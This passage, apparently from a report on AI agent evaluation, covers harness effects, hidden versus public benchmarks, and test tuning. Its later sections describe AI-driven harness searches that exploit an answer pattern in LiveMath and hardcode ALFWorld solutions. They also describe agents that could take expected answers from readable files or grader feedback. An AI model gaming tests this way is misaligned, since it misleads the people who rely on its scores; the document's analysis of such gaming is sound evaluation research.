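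Testing the models' reading separately was misleading in a different way. When Chen and colleagues put all the marked documents in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83%. When the models had to search with the best tool, they answered 35% and 10% correctly. Qwen3-32B failed because it didn't search enough, averaging less than one search per question, and neither the search-tool test nor the reading test measured that. Adding a tool that opens a whole document had a similar result. GPT-4.1 used it about twice per question and gained 8 points, while Qwen3-32B rarely used it and gained about 1.

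The gap between search tools also depends on the size of the document collection. When the researchers enlarged it to almost 10 million documents, Qwen3-32B did better with BM25 and worse with the neural tool, which shrank the gap from 6.9 points to 1.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the small collection is good enough for ranking search tools. That seems right, but a company with millions of documents couldn't rely on the small collection to estimate how much it would gain from a better tool.

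### One model in nine harnesses

Harnesses can make as much difference as search tools. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Harness | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% ± 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3% ± 2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% ± 2.6 |
| TongAgents | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Droid | 69.9% ± 2.5 |
| Crux | 66.9% |
| Mux | 66.5% ± 2.5 |
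| Terminus 2 | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% ± 2.9 |

Anthropic's own Claude Code came last, partly because of faults in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) later repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Some depended on outside software that had changed, some allowed too little computing power for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. Of the combinations compared before and after the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved the most, by 12.1%. The harnesses may also have used different settings for reasoning effort, so the 22-point spread probably overstates how much their design matters.

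A reader who looks up only the model's best score won't see this spread. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, shows every run in its Terminal-Bench chart but lists only each model's best harness on its leaderboard.

Results for one model show that the harness matters, but they can't reveal an interaction, which takes at least two models in the same two harnesses. The 2.1 leaderboard comes close. GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in the shared harness, Terminus 2, and 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex, a gain of 5.2 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4% in Terminus 2 and 83.1% in Claude Code, a gain of 2.7. The difference between the gains is within the margins of error. Even a larger one would have been hard to interpret, because neither model ran in the other company's harness. (The 2.1 board is now archived, with GPT-6 Astra in Codex at the top on 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench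 2.1*.)

Papers often leave out scores for some combinations of model and tool. Patel and colleagues report that a multi-step tool for looking up industrial knowledge reached about 90% with a Llama model and 60% with a smaller Granite model, on only ten tasks. With a simpler search, the Llama model scored between 50% and 68%. They give no score for Granite with the simpler search, so the multi-step tool's effect on that model is unknown.

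Gorinova and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, which found that the same harness made three to seven times better use of its token budget with some models than with others. They take this as evidence that effectiveness depends on the fit between model and harness, but it could equally mean that some models are better in every harness. The three-to-seven-fold difference doesn't show that one harness's lead over another changes with the model, which would be evidence that fit matters.

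### Two setups for the same puzzles

The clearest interaction comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

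| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard harness and less than 1 point with the adapter. Part of the difference arises because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. The model may also need the extra effort in the standard harness to work out again what it has lost. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

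An interaction this large makes it impossible to divide the credit between model and harness. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving the reasoning and condensing the context. If tripling applies to the 7.8%, the older model would reach about 23%. The rise from there to Astra's best score, 99.9%, then looks different depending on the starting point:

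- If the model changes first, it accounts for 55 of the 92 points gained (7.8% to 62.7%).
- If the harness changes first, the model accounts for about 77 of them (23% to 99.9%).

The high score needed both the new model and the adapter, because the same two settings would have taken the older model only to about 23%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits only the harness in its headline.

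The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% in the standard one. The vendor ran this test itself, so the result deserves some caution. If it holds up, the gap of more than 30 points between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness nearly disappears when each model has a harness that suits it.

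ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. This is sensible, because nobody could have predicted either column of the table from the other.

### Predicting an agent's score from simpler tests

Swap experiments are expensive because every combination needs a full run. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict agent scores without running an agent at all. They started with about 60,000 short test items from 19 benchmarks, covering skills such as planning, coding and calling tools. For each of four agent benchmarks, they proceeded as follows:

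1. Set one of 14 models aside.
2. Use the other 13 to choose 100 items, partly for how closely the results on each item track the models' agent scores, and partly for how well the items capture the general differences between models.
3. Fit a formula that turns a model's results on those 100 items into a predicted agent score.
4. Predict the score of the model set aside, then repeat with each of the others.

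The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average. When the researchers used the items to predict which of two models would score higher, they were right 84% of the time. Running the 100 items cost less than 1% as much as the full agent run. PACE's predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so 100 well-chosen simple items can predict a benchmark's rankings about as well as another agent benchmark can.

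The items don't necessarily measure the parts of the agent's job. For SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes bugs described in text, 65 of the 100 items tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the strongest models most sharply, while most of the models can already handle the coding items. The items therefore indicate general ability, much as a vocabulary test might predict chemistry exam results.

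PACE also can't predict how changing the tools or the harness would affect an agent's score. All 14 models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, and the 100 simple items don't involve it. If the shop installed the search tool that returns last year's policy, the predicted score would stay the same.

Predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar models. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 15 models would do on the banking tasks in τ²-Bench from seven scores on ordinary benchmarks, for abilities such as reasoning and using knowledge. They predicted each model's result with a formula fitted only to other companies' models, so that close relatives couldn't make the prediction easier. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings was only 0.42. In PACE's test, 11 of the 14 models had at least one relative among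 the others, which probably made prediction easier. The two studies also used different tasks and chose their test items differently, so the difference in accuracy has more than one possible cause.

Guo and colleagues then had a model read the traces and score seven aspects of each agent's work, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors. These scores predicted the ranking much better (0.69), and both sets of scores together did better still (0.78). But the seven scores came from the same runs whose results they predicted, so they can help explain a result, but the agent still has to be run to get them. The ordinary benchmarks also missed some of what these scores measured. Based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's benchmark scores, Guo and colleagues expected it to average 68.5 out of 100 on the seven aspects, but it averaged 54.8.

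Together with the search experiments, this suggests that component scores can rank search tools that differ a lot, and that cheap tests can roughly rank models that share a harness. But component scores can't reliably predict how many points a swap will add, or which model and tool will work best together. If the shop has already chosen its model, it can skip the full table and run that model with the old tool and the new one.

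### How far one wrong call spreads

Developers could also try to predict an agent's success rate on a whole task from its success rates on the steps. If a task takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 77% for the whole task (0.95 to the fifth power). This assumes that the steps fail independently and that one wrong step always makes the task fail.

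Gurram's experiment tests the second assumption by secretly changing one argument in an agent's first tool call. The error rate rose 22 points across all runs, but this understates the damage because many runs had no working call to change. In runs where the agent made at least one call and every call ran cleanly, the error rate rose from 26% to 71%. Of the 277 tasks in this group that the agent got right without the change, it got 186 wrong with it.

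The other third still passed, which under Gurram's grader means the agent made the necessary call correctly at some point. If an agent recovers from a third of its wrong steps, it succeeds at the five-step task about 84% of the time instead of 77%. A developer who knew only how often each step was right would therefore underestimate the agent's success rate.

The recovery rate also varies between models and is easy to misread. The altered argument raised the error rate by 36 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4.1-mini, but by less than 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's small increase doesn't mean it was more robust. It called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and it got about 95% of the tasks wrong with or without the alteration. Ranking these old models by how little the alteration raised their error rates would therefore put the worst model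 first.

### Blaming a step

When a refund fails, the developers want to know which step in the trace caused the failure. They have to find a step that was wrong, then show that it made the run fail.

Even the first part is difficult. Gurram had three people mark 100 traces as right or wrong, and all three agreed on 91. But they had only a description of each task, without the correct answer. A program could also check 85 of the traces, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18. Gurram checked these 18 by working out what the tools should have returned. The program was right in 16 cases, the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In 8 of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool.

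Language models given the same descriptions also did badly. A panel of three models estimated the harm from the altered argument at 2.5 points instead of 22, mainly because it marked most answers wrong with or without the interference. Close agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The same doubt applies to the 81% agreement between the scorer in *ToolRobustBench* and its human annotators. Developers can help readers, whether human or model, by giving them the correct tool outputs alongside the trace.

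To test whether a step caused a failure, developers can restore the run to that point, correct the step and let the agent continue. Guo and colleagues did this with three models on 13 banking tasks. They corrected faulty steps in some cases and damaged sound ones in others, and repeated each continuation up to three times. For comparison, they also continued from the original step and from a version reworded without changing its meaning. Most of these edits didn't change the average score. After one correction to a tool call, the run succeeded once but failed when they repeated the continuation. Another correction fixed the agent's written plan but left the next tool call unchanged, and the score stayed the same. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that a faulty step is often not the only cause of a failure.

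This is to be expected, because breaking one necessary step is enough to make a run fail, but repairing one step makes a failed run succeed only if everything else is right. Suppose again that a task has five independent steps, all of which must be right. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, 90% of its failed runs contain exactly one wrong step. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it succeeds in only 17% of runs, and 43% of its failed runs contain exactly one wrong step. Looking for a single step that caused the failure therefore makes more sense for an agent that usually succeeds.

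The shop's developers could use the same method on the failed refund. They might replay the conversation from the suspected step twenty times, ten with the step unchanged and ten with it corrected. If the customer gets her £40 in two of the unchanged runs and eight of the corrected ones, they have good evidence that the step mattered. If she gets it in two of each, they should keep looking for the cause.

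## Whether a test set should be public or hidden

Developers need the customer's request, the database and the trace to replay a failed refund. They have all of these for their own tests, and usually for public benchmarks too. For a hidden test, developers and anyone else who wants to check the score have only what the test's holder gives them.

### Publish everything, or nothing

If a test is public, anyone can rerun it, read the tasks to see what a score of 70% means, and report faulty ones. Stanford's HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks, publishes nearly all its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts for this reason. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe the case for complete openness but don't accept it. Supporters of complete openness think secrecy favours whoever has special access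 to the test, and would deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to have an "audit trail" containing audit results, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) calls for releasing results on every item. Outsiders could then compare two agents task by task, which total scores don't allow.

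The case for hiding a test set starts with the risk that models remember answers from their training data. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. People who want everything hidden care more about whether a score reflects real ability than about whether outsiders can reproduce it. A proposal for a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, recommends that test holders never publish their tests and keep refreshing them. According to the proposal, this makes contamination "impossible by design".

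A hidden test set can still leak. Unless the testers have their own copy of the model, they have to send every question to the company that runs it, and the company could store the questions. If the kettle task were secret, the company would still receive the customer's message, the shop's policy and every tool output. It wouldn't receive the answer key, but anyone who read the messages could work out that the refund should be £40. Hiding a test set also doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

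### A public design with hidden content

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise: hide a benchmark's content and publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of combining the results into a total. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores reflect it.

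Suppose a consumer group tests the agents of several online shops. Under this proposal, it would announce that the score measures whether an agent pays the refunds that a shop's policy requires. It would also publish a study of whether high-scoring agents make fewer mistakes with real customers. It would keep the conversation about the kettle and the £40 answer hidden.

The proposal is less clear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the matching rule and the method for totalling scores as content, which they want to hide, but they also list scoring methods among the things to publish. This matters because readers who don't know how much weight refunds have can't tell what a change in the total means. A sensible reading is that the general rules and the weights should be public and only the questions and answer keys hidden.

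### Why uncertainty might discourage gaming

Part of the argument for hiding test content is about incentives. Truong and colleagues treat evaluation as a game in which the benchmark's creator first chooses a scoring method, and developers then choose where to direct their effort.

Say an agent passes 70 of the 100 tasks in a test, and its developers have 30 hours to improve it. They can spend each hour writing a special instruction for one failed request, or spend all 30 hours on a real improvement that raises the pass rate by 5 points on any set of requests. If they can see the test, special instructions for the 30 failed tasks will raise the score to 100%, which is more than the real improvement would add. If the 100 tasks are a hidden random sample from 10,000 possible requests, 30 special instructions will raise the expected score by at most 0.3 points, so the real improvement will raise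 it more.

Truong and colleagues draw on several mathematical models of this problem. Braverman and Garg (2020) showed that an evaluator who wants accurate results and little effort wasted on gaming has to make the scoring partly random. A hidden test set that keeps changing does this, since the same agent may score differently each time. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) considered an evaluator who announces two possible sets of scoring weights and picks one at random. Developers who want to avoid a bad result then have to work on everything. Random weighting can beat the best transparent scheme if the developers dislike risk and know better than the evaluator which parts they find easy.

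Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that it can make decisions less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what people believe about the hidden rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, says that hiding the sampled tasks aligns developers' incentives only to the extent that their beliefs about the tasks are accurate. If the shop's developers think half the tasks are refunds when fewer are, they will spend too much time on refunds. And if the hidden test never changes, several developers can pool their scores to infer what is in it.

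None of these results comes from an experiment with AI developers. The models also assume that developers will game a test they know about. But if a shop learned that a test covered damaged goods and fixed its refund policy search, its customers would benefit. The models are therefore a better reason to hide the particular tasks than to hide what the test covers.

### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests, of which the first two come from outside language modelling:

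| Test | What stays hidden | What the public can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission exam | Questions in current use | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Outsiders can't inspect those questions |
| Face-recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Test images, often even afterwards | Protocols, error rates and detailed reports | Little information about specific tasks |
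| SEAL, run by the company Scale AI | Questions and pass marks | Broad subjects and general method | Scale also supplies training data to clients |
| HELM | Very little, such as some medical items | 42 scenarios, 7 kinds of measure, prompts and outputs | Developers can train on it |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers | New questions, until users ask them | Ranking method and voting data | Some developers have better access |

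The SAT comes closest to the proposal. But an AI company can store every question its model receives, whereas students can't remember a whole exam and pass it on. NIST avoids this problem by having vendors submit their algorithms, so the test images don't have to leave NIST. Most leading AI companies, however, keep their models on their own servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) tries to solve this difficulty with cryptographically secure test environments.

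The comparison illustrates the proposal but doesn't test it, because Truong and colleagues didn't measure whether tests with hidden content give more accurate results. Their ratings suggest that trust doesn't come from secrecy. NIST and SEAL both keep their data hidden, but Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and in SEAL as moderate, mainly because NIST is a public body with nothing to sell.

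### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both sides of the debate over public and hidden test sets can cite SWE-bench Verified, which is public. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks based on past fixes to open-source software, after three experts had reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

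OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full set. The true share for the full set could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but it would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to those, because the audited tasks were not a random sample.

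In 49 of the faulty tasks, solutions passed the tests only if they were written in one particular way. In one, a correct repair failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. Another 26 tasks tested for features that their descriptions left out, and 7 had other faults.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair exactly when given only the task's ID. Contamination makes the faulty tests a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the original repair can also supply the unstated name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned an unstated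 setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Hiding the benchmark wouldn't have prevented all of the leaks, because the repairs were on public websites, where models could learn them, before anyone turned them into test tasks. Only newly written tasks would have avoided this, and OpenAI now says it will invest in those. In the meantime, it recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks.

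The faults in *SWE-bench Verified* seem to support openness, because outsiders could find them too. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its page, following its own review. Yet companies kept using the scores in model launches for about a year and a half. Publishing a test lets people check it, but someone still has to do the checking and others have to act on the results.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

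FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is mostly hidden. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors.

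In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch wrote that it and OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. It added that OpenAI's employees had publicly called the problems "strongly held out". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

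In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this holdout wouldn't settle the matter, because OpenAI would own the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. His demand is reasonable, since a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch later met the demand in part. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, it was withholding 20 of the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, from OpenAI altogether. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the scores on each part:

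| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Score on those | Epoch held out the solutions | Score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did in the easier tiers but scored lower on them in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The easier tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so the standard error of the difference there is about 7.5 points, and a gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. The holdout results are therefore good evidence against a very large advantage from having the solutions, but they can't rule out a modest one.

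The hidden problems also contained many errors. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The full audit raised this to 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

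Readers had therefore been seeing scores that were too low, and almost none of them could have found out why. Still, the errors lasted about as long as those in the public SWE-bench Verified. In both cases, a systematic audit by an organisation that had helped create the test finally exposed the scale of the problem.

The current version has 338 problems, twelve of them public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page discloses this access and the funding. When this version came out in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, even though Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access.

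### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes produce a rating for each model. But a developer can still gain an advantage by trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that an undisclosed policy had let a few companies test many versions privately. They found that one company, which Truong and colleagues identify as Meta, had tested 27 versions before a release.

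Choosing the best score from many models inflates the result even if the models are equally good. If a company submits 27 identical models and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this:

- It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. Large companies test more because they build more.
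- The study's estimate that private testing could add 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.
- The study's claim that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112% came from a different benchmark, with 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge.

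Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that defends the smaller estimate, simulates identical versions, and real versions differ. A company that tries 27 versions can pick the one whose style Arena's voters like best, and new votes from similar people won't correct for that. Arena sees this as helping developers find their best model, which is partly true. It is also tuning to the test, which a developer with one attempt can't do. Willison criticised Arena's first public replies for avoiding this point.

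Outsiders couldn't easily have discovered the private attempts. LMArena promised that anyone could audit the leaderboard from the data it released, but it published results only for publicly available models. Readers could therefore recalculate the ranking without learning how many unreleased versions had been tested for each entry. LMArena could publish the number of attempts without revealing any new questions.

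### Who should hold a hidden test

People who favour public tests and people who favour hidden ones mostly agree that answer keys can be wrong and that models can memorise them. They disagree about whether outsiders can check a hidden test well enough to trust it. A score is trustworthy only if the tasks are sound, the developers haven't seen them, and the published result isn't the best of many undisclosed attempts. Whoever holds the test can report on all three conditions without publishing the tasks, and can let outside auditors inspect them, but everyone else still has to trust the holder or the auditors.

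Who holds a hidden test therefore matters as much as whether it is hidden. A developer that holds its own test has the most to gain from a flattering score. An independent group has less to gain, but hard tests are expensive, and Epoch turned to OpenAI for money only after approaching several other possible funders. The companies most interested in such tests may also be the ones whose systems are being tested. A public body such as NIST avoids this conflict if taxpayers cover the cost, which is a good reason for it to hold the tests that governments or large buyers rely on.

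The shop can use a simpler arrangement. Its developers should see their everyday regression tests, but a colleague whose bonus doesn't depend on the release could write a separate set of customer conversations, keep it secret, and have someone else check the answer key. That colleague should also record how many versions of the agent the developers submit, because repeated scoring makes a test less reliable even if it never leaks.

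## How agents become tuned to a test

A hidden test reveals tuning only if its tasks differ from the visible ones in the right way, and in 2024 few agent benchmarks met that condition. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, examined 17 of them. Seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any, and five more had or planned a held-out set that was too narrow. Only five met the paper's standard, which depends on how widely an agent is supposed to work:

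| What the agent should be able to do | What the benchmark should hold out | Benchmarks that did, or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Examples with changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Other tasks in that field | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Other fields | 0 of 2 |

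Suppose a company says its agent can handle any customer-service request, but its developers have worked only on refunds. Testing the agent on new refund conversations would make it look good, because whatever the developers did for the old ones probably works on the new ones too. Testing it on other kinds of requests, such as changing a delivery address, would show what it can't do.

The paper's main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, passed 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed instructions for particular tasks, including where to find a site's user profiles. These instructions would fail if the site changed its addresses and would be useless on other sites, but WebArena had no unseen sites to test this on. STeP's developers had set out to automate known tasks,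 so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But a company choosing a web agent could easily have taken the leaderboard as a measure of how well agents handle the web in general.

Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of tuning more serious than contamination. A model trained on a test item may not retain it, but developers can write the answer directly into an agent. Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so an agent could in principle score 100% using only a table of answers.

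### Three routes to a better score

Say the conversation about the kettle belongs to a benchmark. It could raise an agent's score in three ways:

- The company that makes the model trains it on the conversation, perhaps without noticing.
- The shop's developers, or a program working for them, keep any change to the harness that makes the kettle task pass.
- The agent finds the expected £40 refund during the test itself, in a file it can read, or works it out from the grader's feedback.

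Tuning through training is the hardest kind to check from outside. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could only prompt other companies' models and check their output for memorized material. Anyone with access to a harness's code can see changes to it, and anyone with access to an agent's trace can usually see whether the agent used exposed answers.

### Programs that rewrite the harness

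When developers tune an agent by hand, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, call it "benchmark-specific adaptation". Since early 2026, programs have been able to do the same work much faster. One of them is Meta-Harness, which Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe in *Meta-Harness*. It leaves the model alone and repeats three steps:

1. Claude Code reads the code, scores and traces of earlier harnesses.
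2. It works out why they failed and writes new ones.
3. Meta-Harness runs the new harnesses on a set of search tasks and stores the results for the next round.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The traces help a lot in tuning a harness. In one experiment, the harnesses helped a model sort texts into categories, such as the criminal charge that fits a description of a case. When Claude Code could see only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, the median new harness got 34.6% of the search examples right. Adding a model's summaries of the traces made almost no difference (34.9%), but adding the traces themselves raised the median to 50.0%. Traces from a hidden test would presumably help someone tune a harness to that test just as much, which is a strong reason not to release them.

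Some of the improvement carried over to new data. On nine sets of texts not used in the search, the chosen harness averaged 73.1%, and the best harness designed by people averaged 70.2%. For mathematics, Meta-Harness used 250 problems to develop a way of looking up similar solved problems. On 200 unseen problems, five models scored an average of 4.7 points higher with this method than with no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary word search.

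For Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a new harness and to score it. They defend this as standard practice and argue that the benchmark is too small to divide. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for the better of the two harnesses the search started from. They checked the new harness for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can miss subtler tuning, and the 1.7-point rise could also be noise.

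### What carries over to unseen tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did divide the benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave a similar search program 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used another 10 to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models on the unseen tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. When they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the scoring, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

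The figures don't quite support Wang and colleagues' inference that the program overfits severely, because a rise of 2.1 points is small and noise could easily hide a similar rise on 34 tasks. Their comparison with a simpler method is stronger evidence against the program. When they ran the original harness five times on each task and kept any attempt that passed the task's tests, it solved 82.0% of the tasks, while five rounds of harness search solved 79.0% at least once. Much of the apparent improvement in the harness may therefore come from having more attempts.

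Other searches have done better. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and then gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used in the search and from 70.2% to 73.6% on unseen ones. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness developed on three tasks improved most on those three, somewhat on other tasks of the same family, and showed no clear gain on unrelated families. Kapoor and colleagues' table would lead us to expect this pattern. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a search that draws every batch of tasks from five benchmarks, so that a change has to work for all of them.

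Tuning matters less when nobody needs the harness for anything else. Wang and colleagues also let agents rewrite their own harness while playing each ARC-AGI-3 game, and Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The aim was to do well at the current game, so it didn't matter whether the changes would help in another.

### Dividing a gain into its causes

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a search's gain comes from tuning. They ran three search programs with 11 models on four benchmarks, in 25 combinations. In 21 of these, the score on the search tasks rose by more than chance would explain. They divided each rise into three parts:

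- **Tuning.** They disabled every shortcut they could find in the new harness and measured how far the score fell. This accounted for 54% of the rise on average.
- **Extra computation.** They gave the old harness as much computation as the new one used, for example by letting it try several times. This accounted for 14%.
- **The remainder.** The other 32% is the most that could be due to a better harness.

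The remainder can be misleading. In two of the combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on unseen tasks. Evidently, either the method missed some tuning or the gain was a fluke. The 54% is therefore better treated as a minimum for these 21 cases. Most of the models were small and some of the search sets were tiny, so the figure may not apply to a large company's agent.

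One of the benchmarks, LiveMath, consists of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option stated that another was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option that stated this was always the right answer, and all three search programs found the pattern. The unseen questions had the same flaw. With its new harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 unseen questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the 71 (31%) that didn't. Judged by its overall score on unseen questions, the model would have appeared to improve at mathematics.

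On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, the harness for the same small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It then completed every search task without calling the model, because the code contained fixed rules about where objects are kept and how to do each chore. Ding and colleagues had left several kinds of chore out of the search tasks, but the new harnesses did almost perfectly on those too. They attribute this to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harnesses, already knowing the benchmark from its training. If so, contamination in one model can tune an agent that runs on another, and holding tasks back from the search won't prevent it.

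### Agents that use exposed answers

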